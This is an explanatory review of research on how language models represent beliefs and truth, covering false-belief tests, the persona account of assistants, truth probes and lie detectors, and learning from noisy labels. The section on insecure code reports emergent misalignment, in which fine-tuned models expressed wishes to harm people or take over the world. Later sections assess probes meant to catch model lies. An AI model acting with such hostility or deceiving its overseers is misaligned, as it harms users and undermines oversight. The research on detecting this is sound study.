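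The observer in these experiments knows only what the story says, so a probe for the observer's belief identifies facts within the story and might not identify facts about the world. Researchers also disagree about how models keep the observer's belief separate from the character's. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) locates the separation in how the network routes information over one shared slot, which the network reuses for beliefs about beliefs. On this account, a model might not store the character's belief and the facts in separate places.

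Models are still better at tracking the beliefs of characters who aren't mistaken. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier models as somewhat sensitive to what characters believe, but less so than people and easily disrupted by small changes to the story. Sensitivity increases with scale, but in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), every model tested did best when the character had the same information as the observer.

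Models can also confuse facts with the beliefs of the person they are talking to. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested this with questions such as "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. When the beliefs were false, the 15 models averaged 54.4% accuracy on the user's own beliefs and 80.7% on other people's. A later version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the user's belief was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

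More recent results suggest that much of this depends on the wording. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) replaced "believe" with other verbs, such as "suppose", and averaged the results over ten models. With one verb, the models were 50 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones, and with another they were 14 points less accurate on true claims than on false ones. If models couldn't represent a user's false belief, the choice of verb probably wouldn't matter so much. More likely, some wordings lead them to check the claim instead of answering the question. The model would then fail to report the user's belief, but could still have encoded it.

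### What insecure code reveals about its writer

The persona selection model also predicts that training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves elsewhere, if the task reveals what kind of person would do it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to give insecure code for simple programming requests. As Marks and colleagues recount, the models then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world, which had nothing to do with the code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

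On the persona account, the network treats the insecure code as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose a helpful assistant would write insecure code by accident 2% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 40. Four examples multiply them by about 2.6 million, enough to overcome a prior of one in a million. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to follow this arithmetic exactly, and Marks and colleagues think it goes too far to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence.

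One rival explanation is that fine-tuning gradually undoes the earlier training that made the model behave well. Another is that the model contains a general direction for harmful output. Strengthening that direction may be the easiest way to fit the insecure code, and would also make other answers more harmful. Neither explanation requires the model to infer anything about a speaker.

Training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but not if the user's prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. This is hard to explain by the wearing down of earlier training alone. The persona account predicts it, since doing what the user asked is not a sign of malice. But the model might instead have learned to write insecure code only on request, and then the change would not show up in conversations without such a request.

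Evidence from inside the models is also ambiguous. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour. The feature also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. It may therefore represent a bad persona, but a general direction for harmful content would probably respond to those quotes too.

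The best evidence that a model infers a speaker comes from experiments with harmless training examples. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for example, that the United States has 38 states. They also trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. Both results would be expected if the model infers who is speaking, but not if it only learned a direction for harmful output.

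This doesn't prove that the same thing happens with insecure code. One test would be to compare the effects of training on code with deliberate backdoors and on code with careless mistakes. If the network infers a speaker, the careless code should make it less competent at other tasks but not hostile.

### Does the model itself believe anything?

If every statement comes from a character, it may make no sense to ask what the model itself believes about goldfish. Shanahan and colleagues take this position, holding that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and that there is no true voice behind the characters. But they were writing about models that had only been pretrained, and they say it is unclear how well the distinction between simulator and character applies after fine-tuning.

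Post-training makes one persona the default. Almost everyone who uses an AI assistant talks to that persona, so we can ask about its *default belief*, meaning what it consistently says when it has no incentive to say otherwise. This doesn't require the network itself to believe anything. Marks and colleagues similarly attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, rather than to the network that generates it.

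Some evidence suggests that this default exists inside models. Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis" in the activations, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful professionals. The axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters of that kind. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model away from this end, and it then behaves less like the Assistant. A belief the model expresses could therefore change during a conversation because the persona has changed, without any new evidence about the subject.

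The Assistant persona often disappears outside dialogues. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. But the persona can also affect text that it isn't supposed to be writing. In another experiment, the model continued a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. The user would ask the Assistant an easy probability question if the coin landed heads, and for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

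A faithful simulator of the user would have done the same, since the Assistant's preferences don't affect how a coin lands. The result counts against the view that the network is still a neutral simulator after post-training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They discuss the possibility that post-training creates a mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged.

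Even a stable default belief may differ from the network's best estimate of the facts, because it is what the network predicts this particular assistant would say. That prediction depends on both the facts the network has encoded and what it has learned about the Assistant in post-training. Developers can also create such a gap by accident. To keep a model's instructions secret, for example, they could train it to say that it doesn't know them or that it can't share them. Marks and colleagues recommend the second answer, because the first is false and could teach the network that the Assistant is someone who lies.

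## What truth probes measure

A model's answers depend on the character it is playing, so researchers have tried to read what the model treats as true from its activations instead. They give the model statements known to be true or false and look for a *truth direction*, a direction in activation space that separates the true from the false. If w is the direction and h the activations at the end of a statement, the score w·h should be high for true statements and low for false ones. The same direction should also separate statements about subjects that the researchers didn't use to find it.

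Several properties besides truth could produce such a direction, because they go along with truth in most lists of statements:

| What the direction could track | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Common belief | Goldfish forget everything after three seconds |
| The active speaker's belief | A flat-earther describes the Earth |
| Likelihood of the text | "Paris is not in" makes "France" a likely next word |
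| Sentence form | A true sentence contains "not" |
| Compliance with instructions | A user asks for a wrong answer and gets one |

### How a probe can get everything backwards

Suppose a model represents truth along a direction t, and another feature, such as likelihood, along a direction c. Its activations for a statement are then roughly

h = m + τt + φc

where m is the average over all statements, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and φ is +1 for likely statements and −1 for unlikely ones. A simple way to find a truth direction is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. If all the true statements in the training data are likely and all the false ones unlikely, this gives w = 2(t + c), a mixture of the two features. On new statements where truth and likelihood always disagree, φ = −τ and the score is

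w·(h − m) = 2τ(t + c)·(t − c) = 2τ(‖t‖² − ‖c‖²)

If c is longer than t, the bracket is negative and the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, which gives an AUROC of 0. So a score far below chance usually means that the probe responds to a real feature of the activations, but one that is negatively correlated with truth on this test.

### Cities, Spanish words and numbers

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a truth direction in three Llama-2 models. They used statements simple enough that the models very likely had the relevant knowledge, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". When they plotted the activations of the two larger models along the dimensions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed separate groups. A probe fitted only to number comparisons correctly classified more than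 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, though the two subjects have little in common apart from truth.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were only detecting how likely the text was. For ordinary statements about cities, the log-probability that the largest model gave to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85. For the same statements with "not" added, the correlation was −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". They then fitted probes to text that stated no facts and ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. On the datasets where likelihood and truth pointed in opposite directions, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. The truth probes must therefore measure something more than likelihood.

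To test whether the models use the direction, they showed a model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and then a third without a label. They added w to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted w if it was true. An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it normally labels false ones. With a direction from statements about cities and their negations, the effects in the 13-billion-parameter model were 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false.

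But the direction derived from likely and unlikely text also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. The test statements were all about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95. The interventions therefore show that the model uses these directions, but they are weak evidence that it uses truth. The transfer between subjects and the results on negated statements are better evidence.

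Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that this fails to separate truth from common belief. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that such probes find as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". By that standard, the goldfish claim would count as true, since 82% of the texts in the example assert it.

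### Searching for truth without labels

If the trouble comes from labels, one solution might be to do without them. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, or CCS, which relies on logic instead. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and fits a probe p that gives each text a probability of being true. Training minimizes the sum over all questions of

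[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its opposite. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make the first term zero, but its second term would be 0.25, so training favors probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues argued that a model's knowledge has this structure and that few other features do.

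Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss on contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes/no property of the questions. Suppose s(q) is 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe can output p(x⁺) = s(q) when the question is paired with "yes" and p(x⁻) = 1 − s(q) when it is paired with "no". The first term of the loss, [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]², becomes [s − (1 − (1 − s))]² = 0. The second, min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))², is also zero because either s or 1 − s is zero. The probe therefore minimizes the loss by answering "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest.

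Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for any CCS probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. Training might not find that probe, and a linear probe might not be able to express it. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias, so they ran experiments to see which probes it finds in practice.

They first used film reviews, where the right answer is whether the review is positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

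In a more realistic version, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave her opinion of each review, with the opinion chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion and no longer predicted the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than representing her beliefs.

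Another experiment makes that explanation less likely, because Alice never gives an opinion on the text being sorted. The model had to sort short texts by topic after seeing examples of Alice's answers. She was right about everything except companies, which she always got wrong because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies and were mostly right about the other topics. The rest were right about companies too. The probes differed only in their random starting values, and the CCS loss gives no basis for preferring either group.

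Probes that Farquhar and colleagues fitted with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. The difficulty was picking them out from the other features. Stricter rules of logic might exclude bananas and sheds, but not Alice, whose opinions can be as consistent as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to have many such features, for the beliefs of political groups, famous people and whole cultures. CCS also doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so someone still has to supply that.

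### Sentences with "not"

Labels alone don't solve the problem either. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used labelled statements to train probes on a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters. The probes classified 81% to 83% of statements about science correctly, although none from that set were in the training data. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. The researchers then added the original science statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

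The researchers also tried CCS, pairing each statement with its negation. The loss was close to zero, but the accuracy was no more than 57%. At two of the three layers, the probe gave statements without "not" an average probability of at least 0.97 and statements with "not" at most 0.04. It had learned to detect the negation, even though the researchers had normalised the activations in a way meant to hide it.

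In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that truth probes fail more because models are weak than because the probes are flawed. They fitted probes to ordinary statements on six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for the smallest Llama-2 models, worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six for the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. This is encouraging, although "worked" means only an AUROC above 0.5. The probes weren't creating the separation themselves, since probes fitted to a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model.

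The choice of layer matters too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at each of the 32 layers of the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, which means that in nearly every pair of a true and a false statement, they scored the false one as more likely to be true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

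The calculation above would predict this if c stood for how closely the things in a sentence go together. Paris goes with France whether or not the sentence contains "not", so this feature agrees with truth in ordinary statements and opposes it in negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth came from a direction that flips with negation, and how much from one that doesn't. At layer 7, the direction that flips accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't flip accounted for the larger share. Bao and colleagues took their activations for the 8-billion-parameter models from layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attribute to the models may come from probing too early a layer.

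Even in later layers, there may be no single direction for truth. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original. Probes also transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities were in a given country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. These were small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But if people don't know whether a claim is true, a model will probably have to work it out rather than recall it, so poor transfer to reasoning would be a serious limitation.

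### Does a model that plays Darwin believe in the aether?

Role-play lets researchers separate two of the candidates in the table, because a character can believe things that the model would ordinarily deny. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past. For each, they collected falsehoods the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and falsehoods on similar topics the person would have rejected. A probe that measured only truth should score both kinds alike.

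The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play these characters in several ways. The two simplest were a prompt describing the character and a series of biographical questions and answers. They also fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. The most intensive method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and views. It trains the model first to prefer answers that fit the description over the model's own, and then on self-descriptions the model has written in character. When asked about its name, birthplace and so on, the model answered in character every time with a prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. For comparison, the researchers included models with emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training).

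They scored statements with truth probes and rescaled the scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. They fitted a new probe to each retrained model because training can rotate the truth direction. They also adapted two behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe facts implanted by researchers. In one test, the model asserts a false claim and the user replies that many experts disagree. In the other, the model answers a question whose answer depends on the claim.

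| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke like Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's errors when challenged, often while staying in character. It wasn't just backing down from everything, since it defended 64.9% of the time when the claim was true and the character would have accepted it. Open Character Training went further, making the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original to deny modern truths that its character's era rejected.

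Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's output without much change in what it represents as true, while emergent misalignment changes both. The behavioural results support this, but the probe scores being compared are for different kinds of claims. The +0.05 for role-play is for outdated beliefs such as the aether. The +0.28 for emergent misalignment is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, the claims on which it had the largest effect. On neutral claims, the misaligned models' scores hardly changed. The amount of training doesn't seem to explain the gap, since characters trained with the same recipe and amount of data still showed a smaller rise.

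The character's beliefs also affected the probe's scores more than +0.05 suggests, though not enough to make false claims look true. With every method of role-play, scores fell further for falsehoods the character would have rejected than for falsehoods the character believed. For prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, this was true of all 15 characters.

After fine-tuning, the outdated beliefs scored 0.43 on average. If that was a rise of only 0.05, they scored about 0.38 before the model was playing a character, well above ordinary false statements. A pure measure of truth would have put them near 0. The aether, for example, sounds like physics, and many books once presented it as fact, so the probe may partly measure how plausible a claim sounds or how often people have asserted it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence. But they found that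 statements with higher scores were more likely to survive a challenge. The survival rate was about 7% at one standard deviation below the average score and 27% at one above. So the scores measure something that affects behaviour, though the relationship is weak.

A probe can contradict a model's answer without the model lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that in two older models most such disagreements occurred when either the probe or the answer was uncertain. Cases where both were confident and only the probe was right were rare on two of the three datasets.

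### Flat-earthers, wizards and lie detectors

Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's part of the conversation, so the character wasn't the one speaking. Scoring them as the model's own words made little difference, but the researchers had still supplied them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models write the falsehoods themselves. They used 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a medieval physician. Three models answered 1,486 yes/no questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which produced 8,916 answers. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, for example, the assistant said it was real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

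They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which they established by asking the ordinary assistant each question five times. This includes answers the model gives while playing a role, because the user gets the same false information whatever the reason for it.

They then tested eight earlier probes and a version of one that they had adapted to conversations. At first, most of the probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer came after the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and every false one after a prompt describing a character. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting which kind of prompt came before the answer, without any information about truth.

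To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the character's prompt, a design they call *shared-persona prefill*. The probe has to classify "the Moon landing was real" as true in a conversation where the model would ordinarily give the opposite answer. The true answer is then less likely than the false one and goes against the prompt, so a probe that relied on likelihood or obedience should do worse than chance.

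Three further tests each set truth against one rival:

- **Likelihood:** The model sees a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, along with many rounds in which the assistant answers wrongly. A wrong answer then becomes the more likely continuation.
- **The character's belief:** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the answer to agree or disagree with her.
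- **Compliance:** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. To the question "What is 7 + 6?", the correct answer is in round brackets and the wrong one, "[11]", follows the instruction.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for von Klinski and colleagues' new probe and five of the others, listed by what each probe was fitted to.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
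|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True and false statements in a conversation | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
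| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |

Two probes that had seemed good fell below chance once both answers followed the same prompt. The one based on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it ranked a false answer above a true one about two times in three. A third probe, already close to chance, fell to 0.325. The researchers also put both answers after the ordinary assistant's prompt, and most of the earlier probes did better there than after the character's prompt. So the drop doesn't come merely from giving a model words it wouldn't have produced in that context.

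Compliance was the biggest problem for the earlier probes. All but one scored below chance on the compliance test, and the exception got every pair the wrong way round on the test of the character's belief. This makes sense because developers train models to be honest. In most data a true answer is also an obedient one, so a probe can easily confuse truth with compliance.

The new probe avoids this because its training data includes, besides simple facts, questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, with an order to answer "No" whatever the question. Both answers appear in the data, and the label depends only on the facts. In the calculation above, c would cancel out and leave w = 2t if the other feature agreed with truth in half the statements and disagreed in the other half. The same idea seems to work here, since a nearly identical probe trained without these extra questions scored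 0.105 on compliance.

The probe's perfect scores on the three tests are less impressive than they look, because the researchers designed the training data with those rivals in mind. The score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is stronger evidence, because none of the characters were in the probe's training data. The probe also did fairly well on two other models, Gemma 3 27B (0.900) and Gemma 4 31B (0.988), although one of the earlier probes did slightly better on Gemma 3.

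There are probably other, unidentified confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 with the shared prompt. Likelihood, the character's belief and compliance can't easily explain that. Fictional characters were also the hardest for the new probe on every model. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was only 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes these fictional worlds so extensively and consistently that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real one. If so, a false belief that many people have written about at length could cause a similar problem.

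### Truth or informed consensus?

The new probe probably follows something more stable than the current character's opinions. But von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions on which the ordinary assistant agreed with the accepted facts. The truth, the view of informed people and the model's default belief are therefore the same on every question in their dataset, and an AUROC of 0.976 is equally good evidence that the probe follows any one of them.

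The other designs have the same limit, because their labels reflect what people already agree is true. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would have fit their data just as well as truth, such as being "accepted by the scientific community" or being both true and easy to check online. Researchers can rule out some of these properties with better data, but only where they know the right answer. If the labels contain popular mistakes, a probe for common belief will score higher than a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's own data included the statement that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true.

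There is some direct evidence that truth directions follow the text a model was trained on. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a truth direction that researchers fitted once, to an unmodified model, and then applied to models fine-tuned on text about different "worlds". It still separated ordinary true and false statements well, with a median AUROC of 0.96. Negating a claim from a model's own world lowered the claim's score, while negating one from any of the other three worlds raised it. This held in all 12 cases the researchers could test. The direction favoured a different world depending on the training text, so it was evidently not tracking which world was real. *Believe It or Not* reports that truth probes also often favoured implanted false facts in multiple-choice questions. However, they did so in the original model too, so they may not suit that format.

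To separate truth from informed consensus, researchers would need claims on which informed people are wrong, and labels that don't come from those people's opinions. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest telling a model that an urn holds six yellow balls and four purple ones, and checking whether a probe gives "The ball drawn is purple" a score of 0.4. No one has written about this urn, so the probe can't rely on how often people have made the claim. But any informed reader would also say 0.4, so the test can't distinguish truth from what such a reader would conclude.

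Researchers could go further with a simulation such as Jin and Rinard's, in which a robot moved around a grid that the model never saw in full. They could add comments from simulated observers who describe where the robot is and all make the same mistake about one kind of turn. The rest of the text would still reveal the robot's real position. They could then fit a probe on cases where the observers are right and test it on cases where they are wrong. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the probe tracks the robot's real position, and one near 0 that it tracks the observers' descriptions.

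Old mistakes may be the best test material for ordinary language. The training text of a model trained only on writing from before 1860 would include many physicians' claims that foul air caused cholera, and reports of deaths among people who drank from the same water supply. Researchers could fit a truth probe to facts that nobody disputed at the time and see whether it scored contaminated water above foul air as the cause. Twenty such cases might be enough. A probe that matched expert opinion at the time would get nearly all of them wrong, and random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time.

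A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might never have worked out the right answer. Researchers could check this by giving it the same evidence about an invented disease that no famous physician has written about, and asking what causes it. If the model chose water as the cause of the invented disease but the probe still favoured foul air for cholera, that would be good evidence that the probe measures what educated people believed.

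## Label errors and the annotators behind them

If physicians in the 1850s had labelled a training set, most would have marked "Foul air causes cholera" as true, and asking more physicians would not have helped. But many label errors are not shared by most annotators, and under some conditions a model can give better answers than the people who labelled its data.

### Slips, shared mistakes and differences of taste

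An annotator who presses the wrong key makes a *random error*, unrelated to what other annotators do. Such errors average out. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. A *systematic error*, such as the one about cholera, is one that annotators share or repeat, so more labels don't remove it.

Annotators can also disagree without anyone being wrong. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2023) gives an example from a humour dataset, in which five people compared "Being crushed by large objects can be very depressing" with a proverb about making one's bed. Two preferred the first, one preferred the proverb and two called it a tie, so a sixth vote might produce a winner but wouldn't correct a mistake.

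A label doesn't show which of these causes produced it. Deng and colleagues note that there is no easy way to tell whether an annotator made a mistake or a subjective judgement. Some researchers add control questions with obvious answers and discard the labels of people who get them wrong. This catches careless annotators, but a physician who was sincerely wrong about cholera would pass.

### Inferring the true label from several annotators

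In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to correct for unreliable annotators without knowing any of the right answers. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers. Their model treats the true label as a latent variable and gives each annotator their own error rates. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies its key assumption as conditional independence, meaning that among items with the same true label, knowing one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's.

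For a yes/no question, let μ be the share of items whose true answer is yes. Annotator j says yes with probability bⱼ if the true answer is yes, and with probability aⱼ if it is no. Writing sⱼ = 1 for a yes and sⱼ = 0 for a no, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the probability of a whole set of answers as

P(s₁, …, s_K) = (1 − μ) ∏ⱼ aⱼ^(sⱼ) (1 − aⱼ)^(1 − sⱼ) + μ ∏ⱼ bⱼ^(sⱼ) (1 − bⱼ)^(1 − sⱼ)

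With K annotators, this model has 2K + 1 unknowns. There are 2^K possible sets of answers, and their frequencies add up to 1, so only 2^K − 1 of the frequencies are independent.

As with any two hidden classes, two yes/no answers per item are too few (three quantities for five unknowns), while three supply seven for seven. With three annotators, the solution comes from how the answers vary together. Let dⱼ = bⱼ − aⱼ, which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses. The covariance of two annotators' answers, which measures how much they agree beyond chance, is

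c₁₂ = μ(1 − μ) d₁d₂

and likewise for the other two pairs. Combining the three covariances isolates each annotator:

c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃ = μ(1 − μ) d₁²

To find μ, take each answer's deviation from that annotator's average, multiply the three deviations together and average over all items. The result is t = μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ) d₁d₂d₃, so

t² / (c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2μ)² / (μ(1 − μ))

The right-hand side is the same for μ and 1 − μ, so the data can't show which class is "yes" unless we assume that the annotators do better than chance.

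Dawid and Skene gave an algorithm for fitting the model, but according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody at the time understood under what conditions the model was identifiable. Later researchers established identifiability for several versions of the model, sometimes using three-way statistics like t.

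### When the annotators share a belief

The hidden class in this derivation can be any variable that makes the annotators independent of each other, whether or not it is the truth.

Suppose that annotators judge a large set of statements and know only what most people believe about each one. Popular belief accepts half of the statements and is correct about 90% of them, whichever way it goes. Each annotator reports the popular belief 95% of the time and slips the other 5%, independently of the rest. An annotator is then right about the facts with probability

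0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

If the annotators shared only the truth, the covariance between two of them would be 0.25 × (0.86 − 0.14)² ≈ 0.13. The actual covariance is 0.25 × (0.95 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.20, because they also share the popular mistakes. The Dawid-Skene method fits the data perfectly by treating popular belief as the true label, and it estimates that every annotator is 95% accurate.

The method also becomes far too confident. If five annotators all say yes to a statement, it gives odds of 19⁵ to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1, that yes is the right answer, but such statements are true only about 90% of the time.

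A fourth annotator would supply 15 quantities for nine unknowns, enough to test the independence assumption. The test could expose a group in which only some annotators share a mistaken belief. But here the annotators would pass, because they are independent once the popular belief is fixed.

Annotators may make mistakes on the same items because those items are difficult, not only because the annotators share beliefs. Researchers have added item difficulty to the model, but *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation* says it is unclear whether these more complex versions are identifiable.

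### Learning from mostly random labels

A neural network can average out random errors without modelling the annotators. For *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took correctly labelled images and added many copies with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90% of new images correctly after training with 100 random labels for every original one. A random choice among ten digits is right a tenth of the time, so only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. On the harder CIFAR-10 images, a network reached 85% with ten random labels for every original one.

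The random labels push the network's parameters in conflicting directions, so their effects roughly cancel out, while the correct labels keep pushing the same way. The network does need more correct labels as the proportion of random ones grows. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

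Rolnick and colleagues then made some wrong labels more common than others. The networks coped as long as the correct label remained the most common by at least a small margin. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a related result for an ideal case, in which errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and the amount of data grows without limit. With K classes, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy if the share of wrong labels, p, satisfies

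p < (K − 1)/K

If a fraction p of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes, each wrong label has probability p/(K − 1) and the correct one has 1 − p. The correct label is therefore the most common as long as p is below (K − 1)/K. This limit is 90% for ten digits, just above the 89% of wrong labels in the MNIST experiment, and 50% for a yes/no question.

In the goldfish example, 60% of annotators accept the false claim, so a network that averages their labels well will learn the wrong answer. Annotators who are right 99% of the time overall but mostly wrong about fish will still teach a network to be wrong about fish. The MNIST experiment included nothing like a popular misconception about certain items, because its noise could depend on the correct digit but not on the particular image.

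### Outplaying the players in the data

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. The training data included each game's moves and final result but not the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and both models played at a level of about 1,500.

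They could do this only because they didn't imitate people exactly. Suppose that in a certain position, 40% of players find the best move and the rest are split evenly between six different blunders. A model that reproduces these frequencies will blunder 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best person it learned from, assuming everyone contributes equally to the data in every position. But its users can lower the *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. Near a temperature of zero, it always plays the most common move, which here is the best one. This is like taking a majority vote among the players.

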